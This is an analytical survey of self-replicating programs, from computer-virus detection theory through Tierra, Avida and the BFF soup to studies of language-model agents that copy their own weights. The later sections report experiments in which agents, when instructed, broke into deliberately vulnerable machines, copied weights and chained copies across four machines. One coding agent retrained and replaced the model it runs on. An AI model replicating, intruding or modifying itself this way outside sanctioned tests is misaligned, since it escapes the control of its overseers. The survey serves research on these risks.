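Cohen showed that for every detector there is a virus it misclassifies, but his argument uses a different virus for each detector. In *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (2000), David Chess and Steve White described a single virus, W, that no detector can recognise without error. Spinellis cites W as a virus that can evolve to contain the detection program.

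Each form of W contains a test that takes a program's text and returns yes or no. The form runs the test on its own text and stops if the result is yes. If the result is no, it spreads and replaces the test in the new copy with a randomly chosen program. The original form's test always returns no, so the original spreads.

The random replacement could be any program, so for any proposed detector C, one possible form of W uses C as its test. If C classifies this form as infected, the form stops and does nothing, so C has raised a false alarm. If C classifies it as clean, it spreads, and C has missed a case of W. A scanner could still flag every program with W's general structure if its users accepted alarms about programs that do nothing.

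Bonfante and colleagues consider a more lenient standard, under which a detector must flag every infected form of a virus but may also flag other programs that behave exactly like an infected form. Few users would mind such false alarms. They prove that for some viruses no detector can meet even this standard. The virus in their proof is very artificial, because its "infected forms" are all the programs that halt when given their own text, and these have nothing else in common. They also prove that for some rules B an algorithm can recognise every virus, which they describe as one of very few positive results about detection. In their simplest example, the rule makes every program a virus, so the algorithm can always answer yes.

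Spinellis's mutating virus, described in the previous section, is of more practical interest because the defender already knows the virus. If a known virus never changes, a good search method can find its pattern in about as many steps as there are characters in the file and the pattern combined. Spinellis's virus tests a new combination of values for a logical formula each time it copies itself, so recognising its descendants is at least as hard as satisfiability, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether any combination of values makes a formula true.

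Spinellis concludes that reliable detection is NP-complete, but he shows only that it is at least as hard as satisfiability. For a problem to be NP-complete, it must also be possible to check a proposed proof of a "yes" answer quickly. For his own virus, a combination of values that makes the formula true is such a proof. For mutating viruses in general, the only proof that a file descends from the original may be the whole chain of copies between them. In his example, that chain has 2^N steps for a formula with N variables, or about 10^15 steps for 50 variables. The problem could therefore be harder than he claims.

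### A rule fixed in advance

Adleman's A, Bonfante and colleagues' B, and Gen are all computable functions, and one has to specify the function before asking whether something is a virus. Fixing the function in advance excludes more than requiring it to be computable, since a program could not follow a rule that no algorithm can carry out. Once someone has written Gen, its ten-thousandth form is determined, even if nobody has worked it out. Random choices like those in W fit the scheme only if the random numbers count as an extra input.

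The theory does not account for copying errors. If a faulty disk changes one character of v, the result is a different program, which may fail to run or may spread better than v. The altered program is still a virus for some rule, because every program is a virus for S, but knowing that rule would not help predict the error or show whether the altered program leaves more copies than v. The theory has no population in which two variants could compete, so it cannot represent selection between them.

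## Tierra, Avida and the program soup: self-copying programs that evolve

Researchers in artificial life built the competing populations that virus theory leaves out, because they wanted to know whether self-copying programs would evolve.

### The Darwinian criterion

For a population to undergo Darwinian evolution, its members must reproduce, they must differ in ways that their offspring inherit, and some of those differences must affect how many offspring they leave. *Ontology for the Avida digital evolution platform* calls these conditions replication, heritable variation and differential fitness.

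Nisioti and colleagues describe a shorter version, which counts a system as alive if it shows multiplication, variation and heredity. Photocopied pages pass this test but normally fail the longer one, because what is written on a page rarely affects how often people copy it.

The biologist Thomas Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, counted a system as living if it replicates itself and is capable of open-ended evolution, by which he meant evolving structures its designer did not build in. He thought computer viruses and worms could replicate but not evolve. Viruses that change form are a weak counterexample, because their programmers wrote the procedure that changes them.

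Ray also objected to most existing simulations of evolution, in which the simulator scored candidates by a formula and copied the winners itself. The candidates therefore could not get better at copying themselves or succeed in any way the formula ignored. He wanted programs that copied themselves, so that the only measure of success would be how many copies they left.

### A computer designed for evolution

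Ray ran his programs on Tierra, a computer that exists only as software on another computer. He did this partly for safety, since a virus that evolved on real machines could be hard to eradicate. He also thought ordinary machine code was too brittle, because almost any random change to it produces a program that doesn't work.

Ordinary machine code contains many exact numbers, such as the memory address to jump to, and a jump to the wrong address usually ruins the program. Tierra's 32 instructions contain no numbers. Two of the instructions do nothing and serve as marks, written here as 0 and 1. A jump instruction followed by 0001 sends the processor to the nearest complementary pattern, 1110. Ray took the idea from proteins, which bind to each other by complementary shapes.

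The programs share a memory of 60,000 instructions, called the soup. A program can write only in its own block of memory and a second block that it reserves for its offspring, but it can read or run any code in the soup. Each program has its own simulated processor, and the processors take turns running. The experimenter can set the length of a turn to favour short programs, long programs or neither. When the soup is about 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs. It generally deletes older programs first, and errors move a program closer to deletion.

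Mutations in Tierra have several sources. The system flips a random bit in the soup about once for every 10,000 instructions it executes. It also flips a bit about once for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copy. Occasionally an instruction misfires, for example by adding two instead of one.

Ray started each run with a single program of 80 instructions, known as the ancestor, which he had written to debug the simulator. It copies itself as follows:

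1. It searches for the mark 1111 at its beginning and 1110 at its end, and records the two addresses.
2. It subtracts one address from the other to get its length, and reserves a free block of that size.
3. It calls its copying code, which carries the mark 1100 and copies the program into the new block one instruction at a time.
4. It executes a "divide" instruction, which gives the offspring a processor and ends the parent's right to write in the offspring's block.

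The parent then goes back to reserve another block. It doesn't measure itself again.

The ancestor has no separate description of itself. The instructions that do the copying are also the ones copied, so it is closer to von Neumann's machine without a tape than to his automaton. Ray compared it to the RNA world, a hypothetical early stage of life in which the same molecules carried genetic information and catalyzed reactions. Without a separate description, the ancestor fails a strict reading of Langton's criterion. This seems to count against the criterion, since the ancestor's descendants evolved a good deal.

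### Parasites and resistance

The ancestor and its offspring fill the soup with about 375 programs within some 400,000 executed instructions. After that, programs of other lengths appear:

| Length in instructions | What the program does |
|---|---|
| 80 | Copies itself (the ancestor) |
| 45 | Uses another program's copying code |
| 79 | Copies itself and resists the 45-instruction parasite |
| 51 | Uses the copying code of a resistant 79-instruction program |
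| 80, with 19 changed | Copies itself and takes over the processors of parasites |
| 61 | Copies itself only when it lies next to similar programs |
| 27 | Sits between 61-instruction programs and captures their processors |

The 45-instruction parasite can arise when a one-bit mutation changes the mark on the ancestor's copying code from 1100 to 1110, which also marks the end of the program. A program with this mutation calculates its length as 45 and produces a child with only the first 45 instructions, which do not include the copying code.

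That child cannot reproduce alone. But when it calls for code marked 1100, Tierra searches the neighbouring memory as well, usually up to 200 to 400 instructions away. If an ordinary program is within range, the child's processor runs that program's copying code to copy the child's 45 instructions, then returns. The host loses nothing directly, although it now has a competitor that is quicker to copy. When parasites become too common, many of them cannot find a host. Their failed calls count as errors, so the reaper deletes them sooner and the hosts recover. The two populations rise and fall in cycles, much like those of predators and prey.

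Ray tested resistance by placing a parasite between two programs of a particular 79-instruction type. The parasite reproduced a little and then died out, whereas it coexisted indefinitely with the ancestor. In some runs, resistant programs dominated for long periods before 51-instruction parasites overcame their resistance. Ray tested 15 variants of the 51-instruction parasite against the resistant 79-instruction type, and only one could survive on it.

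Parasites can also be exploited. When a parasite's processor runs the copying code of the modified 80-instruction program, the code loads the processor with that program's address and length instead of returning it to the parasite. From then on, the processor copies that program. Programs of this kind drove the parasites to extinction.

These interactions satisfy the Darwinian criterion, and Ray had not programmed any of them. They also affected diversity. With mutation switched off, he ran 20 sizes of ordinary program together, and only the eight smallest survived. When he added the 45-instruction parasite to the same mixture, 16 sizes remained, including the parasite.

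It is more doubtful whether evolution in Tierra is open-ended. In later runs that favoured short programs, the smallest self-copier had 22 instructions and reproduced in 146 steps, compared with the ancestor's 839. Other runs stopped at 27 or 30 instructions and got no further however long they continued. Lance Williams, a computer scientist at the University of New Mexico, complained that programs that copy themselves had evolved only "degenerate" methods of replication. He started instead with a program that reproduces by compiling its own source code, and from it he evolved a more complex and more efficient one. His complaint seems a little too strong, because one long Tierra run produced a 36-instruction program that used a trick known to human programmers. It copied three instructions on each pass through its loop, which reduced the steps needed per instruction from ten to six.

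A population of self-copying programs can also persist without exact copying. Ray observed chaotic periods in which many such programs coexisted but none produced offspring even of its own length. Under a definition that requires exact copies, replication had stopped in these periods, although the soup was full. Cohen's viral sets fit these periods better because a member of a set can produce a different member. But a population can tolerate only a limited amount of error. Two populations died out after their programs had grown about tenfold while the mutation rate stayed the same, and in one of them the last programs left only sterile offspring.

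### Does the parasite replicate itself?

The 45-instruction parasite measures itself, reserves memory, calls another program's copying code and divides from its child. It lacks only the loop that copies instructions. If a self-replicating program must contain its own copying procedure, the parasite doesn't qualify. The ancestor doesn't contain the whole procedure either, because Tierra's simulated hardware searches for its marks, finds it free memory and gives its child a processor.

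The ancestor arguably depends only on the laws of its world, while the parasite depends on another inhabitant. The difference matters because hosts, unlike laws, can run out or become resistant. But it doesn't rule out calling the parasite a replicator, since a tapeworm also depends on another organism and still reproduces.

Ray made the problem harder by cutting the ancestor into two overlapping programs, one with 46 instructions and one with 64. Each lacked some of the code it needed to copy itself alone, but together they both multiplied and coexisted stably. If only programs with a complete copying procedure are replicators, then nothing in that soup replicates itself except the pair, which is not a single program with a beginning and an end.

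The Darwinian criterion avoids this difficulty because it doesn't depend on what does the copying. Parasites multiply, their offspring inherit their differences, and one 51-instruction variant survived on resistant hosts where 14 others could not. Parasites therefore meet the criterion as well as the ancestor does, though one still has to report what they need from their surroundings, including a host.

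### Avida and the evolution of complex functions

Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created Avida at the California Institute of Technology in 1993, according to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*. As in Tierra, a hand-written ancestor program copies itself instruction by instruction into new memory, and its descendants compete for space and processor time. *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism* describes a mutation as a copying error that replaces an instruction with a randomly chosen one.

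The main difference is that Avida can give a program extra processor time for doing a computation, such as adding two numbers. A program with more processor time copies itself faster. The experimenter decides which computations get extra time, so Avida brings back some of the artificial selection that Ray wanted to avoid. But the programs still copy themselves, and the experimenter doesn't specify how they do the computations.

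In the experiments described in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, programs can earn rewards for nine logic functions, which they have to build from one instruction, NAND. NAND takes two bits and gives 0 if both are 1, and otherwise gives 1. The number of NANDs that a function needs is a convenient measure of its complexity:

| Function | One way to build it | NANDs |
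|---|---|---|
| NOT x | x NAND x | 1 |
| x AND y | NOT (x NAND y) | 2 |
| x OR y | (NOT x) NAND (NOT y) | 3 |
| x EQUALS y | (x NAND y) NAND (x OR y) | 5 |

A program that can compute OR is only two NANDs away from a test of equality. But if the experimenter rewards only the equality test, a program that computes OR copies itself no faster than one that doesn't, so selection doesn't preserve the code for OR while the rest of the function is missing. If the experimenter also rewards OR, that code can spread through the population, where later mutations can add to it. How readily a complex function evolves should therefore depend heavily on which simpler functions are also rewarded.

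In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues addressed the old challenge of whether evolutionary theory can explain complex features of organisms. They concluded that random mutation and natural selection can produce complex functions, and found that some mutations on the way to a complex function were harmful when they first appeared. A program with a slightly harmful mutation may leave a few descendants before it dies out, and a further mutation in one of them may complete a function whose reward outweighs the harm.

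The logic functions in Avida are like the extra machine F in von Neumann's automaton, because a program doesn't need them to copy itself. The rewards for performing these functions provide the selection that von Neumann's argument lacked.

### The program soup

Tierra and Avida both start with a hand-written program. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started with random bytes to see whether a self-copying program would appear.

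The program soup uses BFF, a small programming language that extends an older minimal one. Only ten of the 256 possible bytes are instructions. Some move two pointers along the tape, some change the byte at a pointer, some form loops, and two copy a byte from one pointer to the other. The program and its data occupy the same tape, so a running program can overwrite itself.

A typical soup holds 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. In every round, or epoch, the simulation does the following:

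1. It picks programs at random in pairs and joins each pair end to end into a tape of 128 bytes.
2. It runs the tape until the program ends or reaches a limit of 8,192 steps.
3. It cuts the tape in half and returns both halves to the soup, with whatever changes they have undergone.

The simulation never adds or removes a program and has no formula for fitness. If the first program in a pair copies itself over the second, the soup gains one copy of the first and loses one copy of the second.

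To detect a takeover, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used a measure called high-order entropy. It is the number of bits per byte the soup would need based on its byte frequencies alone, minus the number it needs after compression. A long random string of As and Bs needs about one bit per letter either way, so its high-order entropy is near 0. The string ABABAB… has just as many As and Bs but compresses to almost nothing, so its high-order entropy is near 1. The measure jumps when copies of one program fill the soup.

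They made 1,000 runs of each kind:

| Starting soup | Epochs | Share of runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Random, with mutation | 16,000 | About 40% |
| Random, no mutation, fixed sequence of pairings | 16,000 | About 50% |
| Random, with mutation | 128 | 0.3% |
| Random, plus one hand-written replicator | 128 | 22% |

Replicators appeared at least as often without random mutation (second row), so they don't depend on it. The short runs also suggest that few replicators were present at the start. Only three of the 1,000 short runs ended in a takeover. A hand-written replicator took over within 128 epochs in about one run out of five, so more of the short runs should have ended that way if many random soups had contained a replicator from the beginning. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other.

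One replicator from these runs is a loop that copies a byte to the neighbouring program, moves one pointer right and the other left, and repeats. This writes the copy backwards, but the program reads the same in both directions, so the copy works.

The set-up comes from an earlier experiment by Walter Fontana, in which the soup consisted of functions that acted on one another. His soups often filled with the identity function, which returns whatever it receives and so produces itself when applied to itself. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call this a trivial replicator. Their own replicators are less trivial, since they must run a loop.

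Similar takeovers occurred in other languages. In a version of Forth, almost every run had one within 1,000 epochs. The exception was SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction that subtracts one number from another and jumps if the result is not positive. SUBLEQ can compute anything that a Turing machine can. The shortest replicator that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write was 60 bytes long in SUBLEQ and 25 in a modified version. When they put one of these programs into a soup, its copies often took over. But no replicator arose from random bytes in either version, even after billions of executions. They suspect that the length of the shortest replicator largely determines whether one will arise.

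### Replication by degrees

A takeover is late evidence of a replicator, because many replicators die before they spread. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested individual programs instead. Their detector works like this:

1. Put the program in the first half of a tape, fill the second half with random bytes, and run it.
2. Move the contents of the second half into the first half of a tape, add new random bytes, and run that. Continue until there have been five runs.
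3. Repeat the whole chain with different random bytes, for nine chains in all.
4. Count the positions at which at least three of the nine final first halves match the original program. Then count the positions at which at least three of the nine second halves agree with each other. The lower count is the score.

The score runs from 0 to 64, and a program with 48 or more counts as a self-replicator. Requiring a perfect score would exclude many replicators that copy the bytes that matter but leave some unused bytes of the other program in place. Knierim and colleagues admit that 48 is somewhat arbitrary, but say that any threshold from about 20 upwards gives much the same results. Some programs write a reversed copy of themselves, which then writes a copy in the original order. These programs also pass, because after five runs the first half holds the fourth copy, which is in the original order.

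Cohen's theorem about viruses does not rule out such a test, because every run has a step limit and the detector is allowed to make mistakes. For example, it wrongly accepts a program that consists almost entirely of two alternating bytes, with a four-byte copier near the front. Each copy lands two positions too far along, but because the bytes alternate, 56 of them still match, which is well above the threshold. The copier also shifts each time, and after several generations it wraps round to the front and is destroyed, so the program stops copying itself. A chain of five runs is too short to detect this.

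The detector could also miss a replicator that Cohen's definition would include. If three very different programs produced one another in turn, the fourth copy would be the second program in the cycle. It wouldn't match the first, so the score would be low. Unlike Cohen's definition, the detector requires a good deal of resemblance between copies, and it measures that resemblance. Neither the definition nor the detector shows how much of the copying a program does itself.

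With this detector, Knierim and colleagues could ask whether interaction between programs is a good way to find replicators. They compared the soup with a process that simply generates random 64-byte programs and tests each one:

| Source of programs | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| The soup | 5 million |
| Random, all bytes equally likely | 29 million |
| Random, bytes as common as those the soup writes | 1.7 million |
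| Random, half of the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The byte 64 helps because it can set the two pointers exactly one program apart. By these figures, the last method needs about 53 times fewer programs than the soup. The paper gives the factor as roughly 25, apparently because it counts pairs of programs in the soup.

Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction in BFF is not an unusually powerful way to search for replicators. This is fair, but the result depends on the mixture of bytes used in the random process. With all bytes equally likely, random generation was about six times slower than the soup. It became faster only when the researchers gave it a better mixture, and the best mixtures relied on their knowledge of the language. They considered whether the soup helps by finding a good mixture, and replied that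 a simple hand-made one works better, but nobody gave the soup a hand-made mixture.

A second group of experiments cancelled interactions that combined previously copied pieces of code into larger ones. Replicators still appeared, only slightly less often unless the restriction was very tight, but they no longer took over the soup. The 2024 experiments had treated a takeover as the sign that replicators had arisen. It now seems that replicators can arise by chance fairly easily, and that interaction between programs matters mainly for their spread.

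### The objection about instruction sets

All these programs run in worlds whose designers made copying easy. Ray acknowledged that he had built a computer hospitable to his programs. BFF has instructions that copy a byte, and the simulation places a fresh target 64 bytes away. The version of Forth makes copying even easier, because one of its instructions, run on its own, copies itself into the neighbouring program. A sceptic could say that the experimenters had already built most of the replication they found into the instruction set.

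The usual reply is correct that every replicator, including DNA and quines, depends on its environment. But the same is true of a page in a photocopier, so a better reply depends on how much of the copying the environment does in each case.

The Z80 experiments are more persuasive here, because Zilog designed the processor as a commercial product, not for research on evolution. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put random 16-byte programs on a grid and ran neighbouring pairs on a simulated Z80. The first replicators pushed values onto the processor's stack, a storage area that happened to start at the far end of the neighbour's memory. Replicators that used the Z80's block-copy instructions usually displaced them later. But even here the experimenters helped, by joining the programs in pairs and making every out-of-range address wrap round so that a random program could not write outside the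 pair's 32 bytes.

The objection therefore succeeds against claims like Ray's that it seemed "rather easy to create life". The contrast between Forth and SUBLEQ suggests that the ease depends largely on the language. When a single instruction can copy itself, replicators arise almost every time, but the first ones do very little of the copying work themselves. In a language where a replicator needs at least 25 bytes of working code, it would do more of that work, but none has arisen.

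The objection that the environment does much of the copying is much weaker against the evidence for evolution. Selection requires some programs to reproduce better than others, and in Tierra they differed greatly in how well they reproduced. Parasites, resistance to them, and a loop that copied three instructions at a time all arose from changes to the programs, while the instruction set stayed the same. In the Forth soup, programs that copied their whole tape soon developed from the one-byte replicator.

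These programs depend on a special environment, which limits where they can spread. Ray pointed out that outside Tierra they are only data, no more dangerous than a text file in a word processor.

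## Language-model agents that copy their own weights

Unlike the programs of Tierra and the soup, a language-model agent works on ordinary computers, where it can run any command a person could. If its weights are on a disk it can access, it can try to copy them to another computer and start them there. Several research groups have tested how well agents can do this, or parts of it, when told to.

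A working copy needs more than the weights. The second computer also needs an inference server (a program that loads the weights into memory and returns the model's output) and a harness that sends its requests to the new server instead of the old one.

### Copying to a machine the agent can already use

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in Shanghai tested agents built on two models with published weights, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. The number in such names is the model's size in billions of weights. They told each agent to replicate itself as a running instance on the same device and then left it alone. The Qwen agent succeeded in nine of ten trials and the Llama agent in five.

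Some of the failures show how little information the models had about their own components. In three trials the Llama agent never produced a workable plan. It sometimes failed to start a model server for the copy, or started a dummy server instead. Another agent, apparently trying to free a network port, shut down the server that ran its own model, which ended the trial.

A few months later, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested 32 models. Their working definition of self-replication requires an agent to create, without human help, a separate running copy with the same functionality on a device it can access. "Separate" means that the copy keeps running if the original stops. They left out models such as OpenAI's o1, which customers can reach only over the internet, because the original and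 the copy would both stop if OpenAI switched off its server.

The original agent and its copy ran in different containers, isolated environments that behave much like separate computers, on one physical machine. The agent had to pass four milestones:

1. Log in to a service that allocates the second container, using a name and password given in the task.
2. Transfer the harness and the weights.
3. Install the missing software and start the model server.
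4. Start the harness as a service that accepts tasks.

Larger models had two hours and smaller ones 40 minutes. A trial succeeded if both programs were running in the second container and answered a greeting from the tester. Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten trials. The best two, built on Mistral Large and Qwen2.5 32B, succeeded seven times. Qwen2.5 14B, which fits on a good personal computer, succeeded three times.

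These results show that fairly small models can do the system administration needed to copy themselves, but they are weak evidence that an agent could spread. The agent started in a folder that held everything it needed, with the weights in a subfolder called `local_model_weights`, and nobody was trying to stop it. The test of "the same functionality" was also lenient, because a much weaker model could answer a greeting. Pan and colleagues argue that the copy could replicate in turn, but their success criterion didn't require it to. In a special case of the 2024 experiments, the researchers had told an agent to replicate itself and pass the instruction on, and in some trials the copy then made another copy.

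### Testing the steps separately

In April 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tests the component skills of replication one at a time. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarises its four areas as obtaining resources, getting weights out of storage, setting them up on new hardware, and persisting there. In the best-known result, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families.

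That score counts a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so it can be much higher than the success rate for a single attempt. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 7% of the time will solve the task within ten attempts about half the time. An agent must also complete all the steps in one run. If it had an 80% chance of completing each of four independent steps, it would complete all four only 41% of the time.

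Separate tests are still useful because they identify which skill is missing and can track progress before any agent can complete the sequence. Air and colleagues cite a later report by the institute in which its measure of replication capability rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

### Agents that first had to gain access

Air and colleagues, at the research organisation Palisade Research, combined the steps and also required the agent to gain access to a second machine before copying anything there. The researchers had deliberately made that machine vulnerable. They counted a run as successful if the new model server answered requests, whether or not the copy could make another.

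Agents built on Qwen models, whose weights are public, had to install their own model. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of Claude and GPT private, so agents built on those models had to install Qwen3.5 122B instead, from files on the first machine.

| Model running the agent | Model installed | Successes, excluding refusals | Rate, excluding refusals | Rate over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
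| Qwen3.5 122B | Its own | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | Its own | 0 of 25 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | Its own | 4 of 31 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | Its own | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5 122B | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5 122B | 6 of 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5 122B | 29 of 36 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5 122B | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
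| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5 122B | 0 of 85 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5 122B | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |

The headline rates leave out every run in which the agent refused the task. Qwen3.5 122B refused 77 times out of 124 and GPT-5.4 refused 46 times out of 82. Excluding refusals makes sense for measuring what a model can do, because a determined user could ask again. The last column, calculated from the same counts, better shows what happened when the researchers gave the instruction. It also shows a difference between Qwen3.6 27B and GPT-5.4, which both have a headline rate of 33%. The samples are small, and twelve successes in 36 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 20% to 50%.

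Gaining access to the target was often easier than copying the weights and getting them to run. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs, but it copied the weights in only eight and had a working copy in two. Opus 4.5 copied the weights in 32 of its 37 runs and started a server in 26, but only six of those servers responded. Most of the rise in the success rate within the Claude family, from 6% to 81%, therefore came from getting better at routine installation work.

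To test whether copies could keep copying themselves, Air and colleagues first saved the state of a successful copy, restarted it themselves and gave it a new target. Qwen3.5 122B's success rate, again excluding refusals, fell from 19% at the first target to 9% at the second and 6% at the third, though the targets also differed.

They then tried a chain without restarts, on four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave one prompt to a Qwen3.6 27B agent on the first machine. At each step, the agent gained access to the next machine, transferred its weights and harness, passed on the original prompt, and launched the copy. The chain reached the fourth machine in 2 hours 41 minutes, where the researchers stopped it. This shows that such a chain is possible, but a single run is poor evidence of how often one would succeed. If every step had the one-in-three success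 rate that this model achieved at the first target, only about one chain in 27 would reach the fourth machine.

Air and colleagues concede the main objection, that the targets were undefended. Each had a single, easily exploited weakness and none of the firewalls or intrusion detection that a company would normally use. The prompt also gave the target's address, so the agents did not have to find a vulnerable machine. Every target had the expensive graphics processors that a large model needs, which few servers on the open internet have.

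Qwen3.5 122B takes up about 119 gigabytes, and moving it and then starting an inference server also leaves obvious traces. Air and colleagues reply that such transfers are routine wherever people run models, and that a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. But the ten-day figure covers intrusions in general, most of which presumably don't involve moving 119 gigabytes or occupying an expensive processor, so it probably overstates how long an agent of this size would go unnoticed.

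### Later tests and company policies

Hardware and file size would be less of an obstacle for smaller models. *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes experiments that Anthropic announced on 12 October 2026. They tested whether models could spread through poorly secured household devices, such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. Models with fewer than 30 billion weights could complete separate parts of the process but struggled with the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in tests that Anthropic had simplified by removing some of the security steps.

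Anthropic also forecast that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, with "small weight-based replicators" following soon after. The wording suggests that the earlier replicators would copy something other than their weights, perhaps a harness that calls a model elsewhere. The forecast is compatible with the Palisade chain, in which a model with 27 billion weights had already copied itself three times, because each machine in that chain, unlike a smart oven, had a data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory.

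Bonifacic (2026) did not find the announcement alarming and called the threat "less novel than it seems" in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, a feature for the technology site Engadget.

Anthropic and OpenAI have meanwhile loosened their rules on replication. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy at first treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards, reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024, and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved replication from its tracked capabilities to a research category, where it no longer holds up a release.

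### Does an agent follow von Neumann's scheme?

Von Neumann's automaton copies its description without interpreting it and also follows it as instructions for building the offspring. Pan and colleagues open their paper with his question about whether a machine can replicate itself, but neither they nor Air and colleagues compare their agents with his design part by part. The comparison that follows is therefore an interpretation of their experiments, not one of their findings.

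The weights are a working part of the machine, and the agent duplicates them directly, as a photocopier duplicates a page. The inference server loads the numbers in the weight file into memory and calculates with them. Nothing reads the file as a plan for building an agent, and the numbers don't specify a harness, a server or a folder of scripts. The file does resemble von Neumann's description in one way, since it stays still on the disk while a loaded version of it runs in memory. Xie (2026), in *Dalek*, a design for a self-reproducing agent system, points out that von Neumann needed a description with this property because a working machine may change while something examines it.

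A better candidate is a short text file in the Fudan experiments that lists the software packages the harness needs. An installer reads the list and fetches the packages, much as von Neumann's constructor reads its tape and collects parts. The system also copies the file to the second container with the rest of the folder. It likewise both runs and copies the scripts that start the server.

Pan and colleagues deliberately left some necessary packages off that list. The successful agents noticed what was missing and installed it, whereas von Neumann's constructor would have built an incomplete offspring from an incomplete description. Like Thompson's compiler, the agents added something the description lacked, although their addition repaired the offspring. If an agent installs the missing packages without adding them to the list, the next copy inherits the faulty list and has to solve the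 problem again.

The other parts of the scheme are spread across the agent and its surroundings. The copier is the operating system's file-transfer command. Zhang and colleagues would deny that copying this way is self-reproduction, for the reason they give about copied files. The control unit is the model in its harness, which decides when to transfer files and when to install and start software. The constructor is the installer and the inference server, which the model directs.

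Langton's criterion requires instructions that the system copies without interpreting and that are also executed to produce the offspring. The agent's package list and scripts, which are a few lines of text, meet this criterion. On a strict reading, the weights do not, and the agent reproduces these remaining hundred gigabytes or so by direct copying. The weights run in the parent, and their output includes the commands that build the copy, but with a different prompt the same weights would have produced commands to set up a web shop. They are in the same position as the ancestor program in Tierra, which does the copying and is also what it copies.

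An agent that copies its own weights meets von Neumann's requirement that copies can inherit mutations. If someone retrains the weights before the agent copies them, the offspring has the retrained weights. The copying itself is normally exact, so it produces no new variants.

Xie's Dalek comes much closer to von Neumann's design. It is a running system of small programs that exchange messages, with a text that describes all of them. One function packages the whole text without interpreting it, and another reads the text and installs the programs it lists. The parent installs only the first group of programs in its offspring, gives it the text and starts it. The offspring then builds the rest of itself.

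In one run, Xie removed the program that controls reproduction. A language model inside the system wrote a 2,112-character replacement from a specification that Xie supplied, and the next two generations inherited it unchanged. As Xie acknowledges, each experiment with a live model was run only once, which shows that the process can work but not how reliably.

| Von Neumann's part | Agent that copies its weights | Dalek |
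|---|---|---|
| Description | A package list and scripts, covering only the software | A text that lists every program in the system |
| Copier | An operating-system command | A function listed in the description |
| Constructor | Installer and server, directed by the model | A function listed in the description |
| Control | The model in its harness | A program listed in the description |
| Language model | Copied as a file | Called over the network, not copied |

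The last row shows a drawback if one wants the model itself to reproduce. Dalek's description includes the program that sends requests to a language model and the model's address, but not the model's weights, so every generation calls the same remote model. The agents that do copy their weights mostly bypass Langton's criterion, which Dalek meets most fully.

### A model's access to its own weights

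A quine carries a template from which it can produce its whole text, but a language model has no known equivalent. When the model computes a token, its weights determine how each layer transforms its input, but they are not part of that input. Zhang and colleagues find no established evidence that deployed models have access to their own weights or control over them. Xie, summarizing their paper, states more strongly that a model cannot access its weights during the computation.

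Zhang and colleagues add that the weights are far too large to fit into a prompt. Qwen2.5 72B, for example, has 72.7 billion weights but can take in only about 128,000 tokens at once. Even at one token per weight, which is optimistic, the weights would fill that space more than 500,000 times.

An agent can get around this because it has tools. A file-transfer command copies the weights like any other file, so the model never needs to read them. A Python program that prints its source by opening its own file works the same way and has the same weakness. If someone deletes the weight file after the server has loaded it, the agent keeps running but can no longer copy the file. The agent also has to find the file. The Fudan agents typically began by exploring their surroundings to work out what they consisted of, and the Llama agents that left out the model server had evidently not worked this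 out.

Tools also let an agent change weights that the model cannot inspect. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026 by the security company Irregular, reports controlled experiments with a coding agent on a routine maintenance task. The agent retrained and replaced the model that ran both the application it was maintaining and future instances of itself. It needed access to the weights, training software and a way to deploy the new version, but it didn't need to observe its own computation.

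### What counts as the agent?

To tell whether an agent has copied itself, one must first define the agent. Xie argues that the usual arrangement, a model surrounded by tools and configuration, does not settle that definition. Whoever sets up the same model and prompt twice decides whether they make one agent or two. According to Air and colleagues, an agent must transfer its weights, harness and prompt to copy itself.

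By that standard, the Claude and GPT agents did not replicate themselves, because the new machine ran Qwen's weights. It may also have lacked the parent's harness, since Claude and GPT ran in a harness written for company-hosted models, and the files they installed included one for Qwen. In von Neumann's terms, they acted as constructors given the parts and instructions for a different machine. Earlier evaluations have the same limitation. According to Pan and colleagues, Google DeepMind and OpenAI asked agents to install Mistral 7B, and the evaluation organisation METR asked them to install GPT-J, another small public model.

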